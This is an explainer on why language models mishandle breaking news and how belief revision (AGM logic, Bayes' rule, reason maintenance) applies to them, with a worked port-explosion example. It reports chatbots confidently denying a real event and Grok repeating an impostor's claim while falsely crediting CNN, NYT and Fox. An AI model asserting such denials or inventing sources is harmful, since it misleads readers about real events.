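# Training language models to hold provisional beliefs and revise them as events unfold

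## Why language models go wrong about events that are still unfolding

A large language model writes text by predicting, word by word, how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a large body of text that its developer collects up to some date. People then use the model for months or years afterwards, often to ask about the news. Some of their questions are about unfolding events, meaning events whose main facts people are still establishing. A good answer to such a question expresses a provisional belief, which is based on present evidence, held with a stated level of confidence, and open to change.

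On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relays the results in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. OpenAI's ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to "social media misinformation", among other things. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise. Anthropic's Claude and Google's system did not make this mistake.

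The two wrong answers have three separate causes: outdated knowledge, a failure to search, and a bad inference from a lack of information. These causes have different remedies.

### Old stored knowledge

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn text into a probability for each possible next word. In training, software shows the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. It repeats this across the whole collection of text, and facts that recur in the text become encoded in the weights. What the model can later recall from the weights, without looking anything up, is its stored knowledge. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which there is little or no training text.

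The cutoff is approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's real cutoff can fall a few months after the stated one. Some developers also base the stated cutoff only on the main body of training text, but user feedback they gather later adds a little newer information.

Further training and testing add months before release. The page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026, so the model's newest training data was more than four months old at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's currently listed models have cutoffs in June 2026. As of December 2026, none of these models has any stored knowledge of events from the autumn.

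Using a language model does not update its knowledge of events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that most providers don't change a model's weights after release. During a conversation, the model uses those same weights to calculate each next word from the text in front of it, which includes the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any documents. If a user mentions Maduro's capture, the news becomes part of that text, and the model can reason from it for the rest of the conversation. The weights don't change, so the next person's conversation starts without the news.

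A model's stored knowledge therefore goes out of date with no outward sign. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating training cutoffs, gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model that replies that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025" is wrong, even though the answer is reasonable given its training text.

### A search that did not happen

WIRED attributed the Venezuela answers to outdated knowledge and called them "expected behavior". The training data for the version of ChatGPT that Barrett used ended in September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) rejects that explanation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the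 underlying model in two days.

The difference was retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually by web search, and copies passages from them into the text the model reads before it answers. The model's weights don't change. Accurate reports of the raid were already online when Barrett asked, so a single search would probably have been enough. Retrieval can work well, and in a February 2026 trial by Stanford HAI, a university institute, the best chatbots correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about same-day news.

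Chatbots do not search for every question. Searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, so, according to Columbia Journalism Review, automated routing uses signals in the prompt and its context to determine whether a search is worthwhile. Companies do not disclose how the routing works. This choice comes before any news is retrieved, so a question about who governs Venezuela looks the same the day before a raid as the day after. Perplexity's failure seems to have had a different cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

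Marcus found ChatGPT answering correctly a couple of hours after Barrett's test and guessed that OpenAI had patched the problem. If so, the Tow Center's result on 5 January may be due to the patch, in which case it is little evidence of how erratic the routing was. The result is still evidence against the explanation that the model's knowledge was out of date, because OpenAI could not have trained a new model within hours.

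The system prompt is also separate from the weights. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message, and can include today's date or guidance on when to search. Anthropic publishes the system prompt that Claude Fable 5 uses in Anthropic's apps. A programmer who calls a model from other software, through an API, can write a different system prompt and leave search off, so the same weights can give a different answer to the same question.

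Developers dispute some of the evidence about their products. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) used APIs to put questions about circulating claims to ChatGPT, Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI) and several of Google's Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. These objections are reasonable up to a point, and the error count gives no error rate without the number of questions asked. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's own fact checks were already available, so the retest doesn't establish how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

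The language of a question can also affect the answer. When the ADL, a US anti-hate organisation, asked Gemini in English about American deaths in the war with Iran, the answers named the 2026 war and referred to casualties. When it asked in Persian, the answers treated American involvement as hypothetical. If the same model produced both sets of answers, its training cutoff cannot explain the difference.

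Marcus regards such failures as inherent in language models because he thinks they lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. Columbia Journalism Review calls the failure to search a product defect. The second view fits the Venezuela case better, since two rival systems built on the same kind of model got the answer right. Marcus's claim is harder to dismiss for a model without search or other tools.

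### Treating a missing record as a denial

A model that has old knowledge and does not search could still acceptably answer that its information ends in September 2024 and that it cannot tell whether the event has happened since. ChatGPT instead flatly denied that the event had happened. This was a fault of reasoning that neither the cutoff nor the routing forced.

The lack of a report is evidence against an event only to the extent that the event would have been reported if it had happened. Someone who reads several of this morning's newspapers and finds no mention of an invasion has good reason to think none took place yesterday, because the papers would have covered it. But training text that ends in September 2024 contains no report of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid happened, so the lack of a report should not change a model's belief about the raid at all.

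Presidents are seldom captured, which is a reason to begin with a low probability that one has been. But people rarely ask about such a capture unless they have seen a report of one, so the question itself is some evidence that it happened. Neither consideration comes close to settling the matter, and together they make a strong case for searching.

Perplexity answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Columbia Journalism Review grants that the date makes the answer technically accurate, but that seems too generous, because the date applies only to the claim about the presidency. The answer also said, without a date, that there had been no invasion, which was false. It then suggested that any contrary claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. The magazine worries that a confident error like this persuades correctly informed people that someone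 has deceived them.

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour. *LLMLagBench* found rates ranging from 13% for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from Google. Declining is a crude form of caution, but it avoids falsely denying that an event happened.

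Chatbots should not accept whatever a question presupposes. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that China, Russia, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question. Across all the questions, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. A correct rejection of this kind reads much like Perplexity's wrong one, but it is based on reports about the event, whereas Perplexity's was based only on the lack of such reports.

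### Repeating a false report as fact

The opposite mistake is to believe claims too early. On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. Grok named a suspect on the social network X before the authorities did. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok identified the wrong person.

The false name came from an account posing as a Fox television affiliate in Reno, which had posted the name and photograph of an uninvolved man, Futurism reports, and Grok repeated the claim to users. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes one reply in which Grok attributed the identification to "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", though none of the three had reported it. A reader had no way to see from this reply that the claim came from an impostor account.

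Grok made the Venezuela mistake about the same event. CBS News counted a dozen instances in which Grok stated, the day after the killing, that Kirk was alive. Other replies described reports of his death as conflicting after officials had confirmed it. Making the model more trusting or more sceptical across the board would not have solved the problem, because either change would have reduced one set of errors and worsened the other.

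### Degrees of belief and how to score them

Measuring how wrong such answers are requires degrees of belief. Credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone gives to a claim. A chatbot may state its credence as a number, but more often a reader has to infer it from wording such as "That didn't happen", which conveys a credence close to 0.

The position of a hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain, affects how strongly readers believe the claim. In the NPR test, Meta's chatbot supported a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer did not mention that official confirmation was lacking until its sixth paragraph. By then, most readers would have believed the story much more strongly than the hedge justified.

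Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If a model gives a credence of 0.7 to a hundred claims and about seventy turn out true, it is well calibrated at that level. A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because a credence of 0.7 may have been right even if the event doesn't occur.

The Brier score does apply to single answers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

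Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens scores 1, the worst possible score, and a noncommittal forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by honestly stating the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose that probability is 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

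The score also rewards a model for separating likely reports from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. Suppose 30% of a batch of early reports prove true. A model that gives every report a probability of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.21, but is of little help to anyone who wants to know which reports to believe. A second model splits the batch into two equal halves, one where 10% of the reports are true and one where 50% are, and gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. It is just as well calibrated, but its average score improves to 0.17.

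### The task in four parts

A model that handles unfolding events well holds each belief with the right confidence, states it with its date, revises it when the evidence warrants, and corrects its earlier statements. A model can do any one of these and fail at the others.

Given the evidence, ChatGPT and Grok should both have held an intermediate level of confidence and searched for more evidence. Instead, ChatGPT gave the claim about Maduro a probability of 0, and Grok expressed near-certainty about a suspect whom only an impostor had named.

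Adding a date to a claim keeps later events from making it false. "Maduro is president of Venezuela" became false on the day of the raid or soon after, but "Maduro was president as of September 2024" remained true. A dated claim like this states when it was known to be true, which also lets the reader judge how much may have happened since. Developers' written rules for their models are relevant to such wording.

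A model should keep its belief when new evidence is too weak to justify changing it. After the shooting at Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025, a user asked Grok who had disarmed one of the gunmen, and it correctly named Ahmed al Ahmed. A second user then gave it a fraudulent article that credited an invented man, and Grok switched to the invented name, as Information Age reports. The claim came from a website registered just hours after the attack, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). The article was almost worthless as evidence, so it should have barely changed Grok's belief.

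A correction may come too late for people who have already read the mistake. Grok eventually posted that it had named the wrong suspect in the Kirk case, but CBS News found that by then posts with the man's name and face were circulating across X. A correction can also introduce a new error. Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain. Grok correctly said no, but falsely attributed a remark about the country to Mamdani. After the fact check was published, Grok dropped the remark but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

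## How a belief should change when new reports arrive

Grok dropped the correct name in the Bondi Beach case because of one fraudulent article. Judging how far a report should move a belief requires a standard that doesn't depend on how chatbots behave. Logic provides one for beliefs that are either held or not, and probability theory does so for degrees of belief, or credences. A model that answers questions about the news needs to draw on both.

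The running example here is invented. An explosion wrecks part of a port, and people ask a model whether it was deliberate.

### Adding beliefs and giving them up

The dominant logical account, AGM, is named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who studied in *On the logic of theory change* (1985) what should happen to a body of beliefs when a sentence is added or removed. AGM represents the beliefs as a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody draws all of those conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took the set to hold what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have drawn the conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006).

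Such a set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence, with everything that now follows from it, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it, so it amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion. With *K* for the belief set and *p* for the new sentence:

*K* revised by *p* = (*K* contracted by not-*p*) expanded by *p*

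The hard part is contraction, which means giving up a belief. Suppose a model believes that an outlet called the blast deliberate, that this outlet is always right, and therefore that the blast was deliberate. It cannot drop the conclusion and keep both premises, because they imply it. It has to give up a premise too, and logic alone does not settle which. Alchourrón and colleagues studied a solution called partial meet contraction, which lists the largest subsets of the beliefs that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that the selected subsets share. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how much explanatory power and information each carries, and giving up the lowest-ranked first. In this example, the model has the report in front of it, so it should give up the belief that the outlet is always right.

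Revision built in this way satisfies six basic postulates, and any operation that satisfies all six can be built in this way:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set contains the new sentence.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing that simply adding the sentence would not have produced.
- Vacuity: if the new sentence contradicts no existing belief, revision simply adds it.
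- Consistency: the new set contains no contradiction unless the new sentence is itself contradictory.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect, whatever their wording.

The theory is based on minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. The six postulates do not fully guarantee this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an operation can satisfy them even if it discards the whole belief set whenever the new sentence contradicts it, keeping only that sentence and its consequences. A model could therefore satisfy all six and still forget which port a blast happened in after learning that the blast was an accident. Logicians have since proposed further conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence.

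Success, the requirement that new information always be accepted, is the most controversial of the six postulates and is clearly too strong for news. Grok met this requirement when it accepted the fraudulent Bondi article. Later theories drop it. In credibility-limited revision, a new sentence can change beliefs only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences. Selective revision can accept part of an input, so a model could accept that an official called the blast deliberate without accepting that it was deliberate.

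The original AGM also covers only a single change, whereas an unfolding event requires a series of them. Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 postulates for repeated revision include the condition that when a later sentence contradicts an earlier one, the result is the same as if the earlier one had never arrived. Together with Success, this condition means that the latest report overrides any earlier one it contradicts, regardless of who published it.

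### A mistaken belief and an outdated one

AGM does not explicitly mention time. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that its postulates therefore need drastic modification for the common case in which the situation itself changes. They called bringing beliefs into line with such a change an "update", and reserved "revision" for new information about a situation that has stayed the same. "It was never an attack" calls for a revision, because anyone who believed in an attack was mistaken from the start. "The fire is now out" calls for an update, because the belief that the port was burning at noon is still correct.

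The two kinds of change permit different inferences. Suppose a model knows that exactly one of two berths, north or south, is on fire. If a report then says that the fire is at the north berth, the model can conclude that the south berth is not burning. If the report says instead that the north berth has caught fire since, the model can conclude nothing of the kind, because the fire it already knew about may have been at the south berth. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a book and a magazine on a table.)

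To remedy this, Katsuno and Mendelzon attached a time to every sentence. "The port was burning at noon" and "the port was not burning at six" do not conflict, so a model can keep both. "The noon blast was deliberate" and "the noon blast was an accident" do conflict, so the model must drop one. People who read an earlier answer need a correction after a revision, but only newer information after an update.

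Reports do not always make clear which kind of change they call for. If the noon figure is two dead and the evening figure is five, three more people may have died since noon, or the first count may have missed three deaths. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's formal theory of update depends on several strong assumptions, which may limit its use in AI.

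### Bayes' rule

At noon, one outlet cites an unnamed official who calls the blast deliberate. The report is evidence for the claim, but not enough to justify believing it outright. With credences, a model can raise the probability that the blast was deliberate, whereas AGM only lets it accept the claim or ignore the report.

The standard rule for changing them is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as a short procedure. Set the credence of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scale up the others by a common factor until they sum to one. Possibilities that fit the evidence keep their proportions, so one that was twice as probable as another remains so. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem gives the result:

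P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Writing the same equation for not-*H* and dividing one by the other removes P(*E*), which is often hard to estimate. What remains is the odds form, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(*E* given *H*) divided by P(*E* given not-*H*). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a credence.

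One traditional argument for obeying such rules is that breaking them costs money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so buying both loses $5 whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to conditionalization. The betting argument assumes that people bet as they believe, but some people dislike betting. Other philosophers appeal to accuracy, arguing that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some alternative set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

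In the port example, suppose one such explosion in ten is deliberate, so the prior credence is 0.10 and the odds are 1/9. Suppose also that the probability of an official telling an outlet that the blast was deliberate is 0.4 if it was and 0.1 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the report quadruples the odds to 4/9. The credence rises to 4/13, or about 0.31, which means the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

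By two o'clock, five more outlets have the story, and all of them cite the first. Given that the first report is out, their likelihood ratio is the probability that they would repeat it if it is true, divided by the probability that they would repeat it if it is false. If they repeat whatever the first outlet publishes, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.31. Counting all six reports as independent would multiply the prior odds by 4 six times, for a credence of 0.998. Real cases often fall between these extremes. If one of the five had reached a second official, its report might have a ratio of 2 given the first report, which would raise the credence to 0.47.

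No likelihood ratio can move a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Conditionalizing on evidence raises the credence in that evidence to 1, so a model should conditionalize on the fact that an outlet published a claim, since that fact is close to certain, and never on the claim itself.

If a model joins the two theories by asserting outright any claim with a credence above, say, 0.95, it can assert two claims whose conjunction falls below that threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two claims each have a credence of 0.96 but their conjunction has only 0.94. The problem is worse in longer answers, since ten independent claims at 0.96 have only about a two-in-three chance of all being true.

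### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Sometimes a model cannot be sure even of what a report says. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example was a gambler who looks at a dark sky and becomes more confident, though not certain, that a racecourse will be muddy, and so more confident in a horse that runs well on mud. Jeffrey's rule covers such cases by averaging. If experience moves the credence in *E* to some new value *e*, then:

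new P(*H*) = P(*H* given *E*) × *e* + P(*H* given not-*E*) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the noon report reaches the model in a garbled machine translation, and the model is only 70% sure that the official called the blast deliberate. If the official did say so, the credence should be 0.308. If not, the absence of such a statement counts slightly against the claim, and the probabilities above give a credence of 0.069. The model's credence should be the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.308 + 0.3 × 0.069, or about 0.24. When *e* is 1, the rule gives the same answer as conditionalization.

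Jeffrey's rule has a weakness that matters for retractions. In Jonathan Weisberg's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sees a jelly bean that looks red, then learns that the lighting is deceptive. This should make them less confident that the bean is red. But before they looked, deceptive lighting was just as probable if the bean was red as if it was not. A Jeffrey shift on "the bean is red" leaves both of those probabilities unchanged, so learning about the lighting does not lower their confidence.

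A model that let the noon report directly raise its credence in "deliberate", and kept nothing else, would be in the same position. News that the outlet had invented its official would not change that credence. Philosophers have proposed more flexible rules, but a system builder can more simply represent the report, the reliability of its source and the claim as separate propositions. The source's reliability then bears on the claim as soon as the report arrives.

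### Retraction and the record it requires

At four o'clock the first outlet retracts its report because the official it cited did not exist. The model's credence that the blast was deliberate should return to 0.10 and no lower, because a report followed by its retraction is about as probable if the blast was deliberate as if it was not. The credence should sometimes stay above 0.10, for example if the outlet withdrew the story only under government pressure.

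To get back to 0.10, the model needs to know that the report multiplied the odds by 4 and that the five later stories rested on it. The number 0.31 alone is not enough, because many different histories could have produced it. The next day, investigators find that the blast began with a welding fire, a finding 20 times less probable if the blast was deliberate than if it was not. The last column below shows the results for a model that counts all six outlets as independent and, at the retraction, removes only the outlet that retracted.

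| Time | Report | Likelihood ratio | Correct credence | Credence if every outlet counts separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | None | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noon | One outlet cites an unnamed official | 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 p.m. | Five outlets repeat the first | 1 | 0.31 | 0.998 |
| 4 p.m. | The first outlet retracts | Cancels the 4 | 0.10 | 0.991 |
| Next day | Investigators find a welding fire | 1/20 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

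The second model ends up fairly sure that there was an attack, although its only evidence is an invented official. The correct probability is 0.006 rather than zero because a saboteur could have used a welding torch.

Logicians ran into the same need in AGM. A belief base is a smaller set that contains only the beliefs someone holds independently, from which the rest are derived. Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases, and so revise them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it,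 Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

Computer scientists have built programs that keep such records since the 1970s, and Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems were an important early example. In this approach, now usually called reason maintenance, one program draws conclusions and another links each conclusion to its justifications, the sets of beliefs that support it. When a premise is withdrawn, the second program follows the links forward and drops every conclusion whose justifications have all failed. When two conclusions contradict each other, it follows the links backward to find the premises responsible.

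In the port case, the five later stories would each be linked only to the first outlet, so one retraction would remove all six. A story that cited its own official would survive. Classic reason maintenance treats each belief as either held or not held, so a version for credences would also have to store a likelihood ratio for each report. The basic design of a language model doesn't include such a record, although the text of a conversation can serve as one if the answers in it name their sources. A later section, on revising and correcting earlier answers, covers measurements of how well models do this.

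### Today's credence and tomorrow's

A model that follows these rules cannot expect its credence to rise, or to fall, on average. Let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be the reports that might arrive next, exactly one of which will. After report *e*ᵢ the credence in *H* will be P(*H* given *e*ᵢ). Its expected value is the sum of these possible credences, each weighted by the probability of the report that would produce it:

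Σ P(*e*ᵢ) × P(*H* given *e*ᵢ) = Σ P(*H* and *e*ᵢ) = P(*H*)

The first step applies the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the reports will arrive, so the cases in the sum cover every way *H* can be true, without overlap. Today's credence therefore equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

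At three o'clock, before the retraction, the credence is 0.308 and the interior ministry is about to make a statement. The ministry will call the blast deliberate with probability 0.9 if the blast was deliberate and 0.05 if it was not. The overall probability of that statement is 0.308 × 0.9 + 0.692 × 0.05, or about 0.312. If the ministry makes it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18 and the credence rises to 0.889. Otherwise the ratio is 0.1/0.95 and the credence falls to 0.045. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.312 × 0.889 + 0.688 × 0.045 = 0.308, the same as the credence before the statement.

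An upcoming statement about a suspected attack may well change the probability a model assigns to it by a large amount, but the model cannot predict the direction in advance. If it expects the statement to raise that probability on average, the probability should already be higher. Each hour without a claim of responsibility is also weak evidence against an attack, so if a model reacts to confirmations but ignores silence, its probability will drift predictably upward.

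An honest credence of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Before the statement, *p* is 0.308 and the expected score is 0.213. The statement lowers the expected score to 0.060, so a model that can wait for the statement, or search for it, has good reason to do so.

A related principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called Reflection, is that your credence in a claim should be *x* now, on the supposition that your future credence in it will be *x*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a woman eating spaghetti who is sure that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, and so will have a low credence that it was spaghetti. Her future low credence gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. The martingale property also assumes that the evidence stays available. A language model whose next conversation starts without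 today's reports is in the same position as the woman, unless something outside its weights preserves those reports.

A consistent average rise or fall in a model's beliefs over many questions suggests that something is wrong, but a single large move does not show that the model has broken the rule. A model that never revises its beliefs would pass this test, so the test is useful for catching errors but not as a measure of quality on its own.

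### Disputes over the standard

AGM has separate postulates for contraction, the most disputed of which is Recovery. It requires that when someone gives up a belief and later takes it back, she also regains every belief she lost with it. This seems right for a person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again. It seems wrong in another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, hears that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then says that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again in both the son and the daughter, but the reader should believe only that Cleopatra had a child.

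Breaking news can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose the retracted port story had named a militant group. If investigators later established that the blast was deliberate, Recovery would also restore the belief that the group was responsible, even though that belief rested on the word of an official who never existed.

Recovery is difficult to drop as long as belief sets contain all their own consequences. One replacement that looks weaker implies Recovery anyway. Another construction, severe withdrawal, avoids Recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other. Belief bases avoid this problem because a belief can be removed only if it helped to imply the rejected one, and Recovery does not hold for them. The dispute matters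 less for revision, since contractions without Recovery can still yield revisions that satisfy all the AGM postulates. It matters most when a belief is removed and nothing replaces it, as in a retraction. Belief bases therefore seem to be the better model for news.

Bayes' rule also does not supply the prior. Subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that obey the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add further constraints, such as the principle of dividing credence equally between possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The resulting prior depends on how one lists the possibilities. Listing "deliberate or accidental" gives a prior of 0.5 that the port explosion was deliberate, while listing "attack, welding, fuel leak or electrical fault" gives 0.25. Defenders of the principle, such as Roger White, reply that the mistake is in judging that the evidence favours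 none of the listed options, not in the principle itself. A more practical approach for explosions is to start from how often past ones were deliberate, though people can still disagree about which past explosions are comparable.

How much the prior matters depends on the evidence. With priors of 0.02 and 0.30 instead of 0.10, the noon report would give credences of 0.08 and 0.63, a serious disagreement. After the retraction and the welding finding, the credences would be 0.001 and 0.021, a difference few readers would care about. Subjective Bayesians cite theorems showing that, under certain conditions, opinions merge as shared evidence accumulates. Critics reply that this may take far too long, and that the prior matters most in the first hours of an event, when people most want an answer.

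A prior can also omit the true explanation. Suppose a model considers only sabotage and a fuel leak, with weights of 1 and 2, and then reads a report that lightning may have been the cause. One proposal, by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, is to add lightning and keep the other two weights in the same proportion. If lightning gets a weight of 3, the probability of sabotage falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The proposal doesn't specify what weight the new explanation should get.

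### Whether a language model has beliefs to change

These rules were made for someone who has beliefs, and it is not obvious that a language model does. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) raised this problem for model editing, which earlier researchers had treated as a form of belief revision. Engineers who edit a model usually adjust its weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt, such as one about a singer's latest album.

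A language model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. Because it is trained on text by millions of authors, it may only simulate whichever author the context suggests. Or it may be more like a database, in which case whoever filled it is responsible for any contradictions. Even if a model does have beliefs, its training may never have taught it to change them, because the training text is static and predicting it doesn't require the model to take in new facts over time.

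Hase and colleagues also present the case that language models can have beliefs. Developers train chatbots further to make true and consistent claims, and some philosophers, including Hofweber, argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Some evidence also suggests that models learn more from sources that have proved informative, which would be a rudimentary form of weighing evidence.

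Their experiment shows how far an edit can fall short of Bayes' rule. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on artificial sentences about a world in which some facts make others probable, such as where a person studied and their likely occupation. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the correct credences. They then edited single facts by fine-tuning. The model gave the new answer to the edited prompt every time, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit to where one woman had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change.

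This is strong evidence against assuming that editing a fact in a model also updates the beliefs that depend on it. It is much weaker evidence about how a chatbot responds when it reads a retraction. The model was tiny, it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and it was given the new fact by changing its weights rather than through text it could reason about. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

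The standard also applies whether or not a language model has beliefs. People act on what a chatbot tells them, and an answer that treats six copies of one story as six independent reports misleads them either way. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same report, so a tester needs to know where the model started. The tester can largely avoid this difficulty by asking for the model's credence before and after the report and comparing the change in odds with the likelihood ratio.

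Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give a probability of 0.8 to the words of an answer, or it can be certain to write the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". The probability and the stated confidence can differ, and researchers do not know which better reflects what a model has learned. But readers normally see only the words, so for an answer about the port, the stated confidence should be treated as the model's credence and revised by Bayes' rule.

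## Deciding how to word an answer before the facts are settled

At noon in the port example, a model should give a probability of about 0.31 that the explosion was deliberate. It then has to put that into words for someone who may read only the first sentence. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules about this for their models, and intelligence analysts, climate scientists and reporters have much older ones.

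### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic puts its rules about recent events in the system prompts of its chat apps. It began publishing these prompts in August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024).

According to the 9 November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude's reliable knowledge ends at the end of May 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from today. If asked who holds an office, that person would give the last name they knew, warn that it might be out of date, and suggest a web search. ChatGPT did not answer this way when it denied that Maduro had been captured.

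A second rule is that Claude neither confirms nor denies claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. This stops Claude from flatly denying a claim, or from endorsing a hoax because the user believes it. Read literally, though, the rule treats every claim alike. An informed person from May would find it much easier to believe that a port had exploded than that the moon had, and could say so. The two rules are compatible if the second only stops Claude from asserting that a claim is true or false, and still lets it say how surprising the claim would be.

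Anthropic's wording in 2024 was stricter. In the prompt of 22 November 2024 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, archived in *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic told Claude never to call later events unverified, rumoured, merely alleged or inaccurate, because it "can't know either way". That was sensible for a model without search, because "unverified" suggests that someone looked for confirmation and found none. But the same ban would do harm for a model that can search, since "unconfirmed" is the right word for the noon report about the port. The 2026 prompt drops the list of banned descriptions.

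A neutral answer would have been awkward for one event, because Anthropic knew the facts. On 12 June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic added a notice to the prompt. The notice dates each step, says that Claude knows of these events only from the notice, and tells Claude to confirm them plainly if asked. It also warns that things may have changed since, and tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice on 9 August, wrote that it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode.

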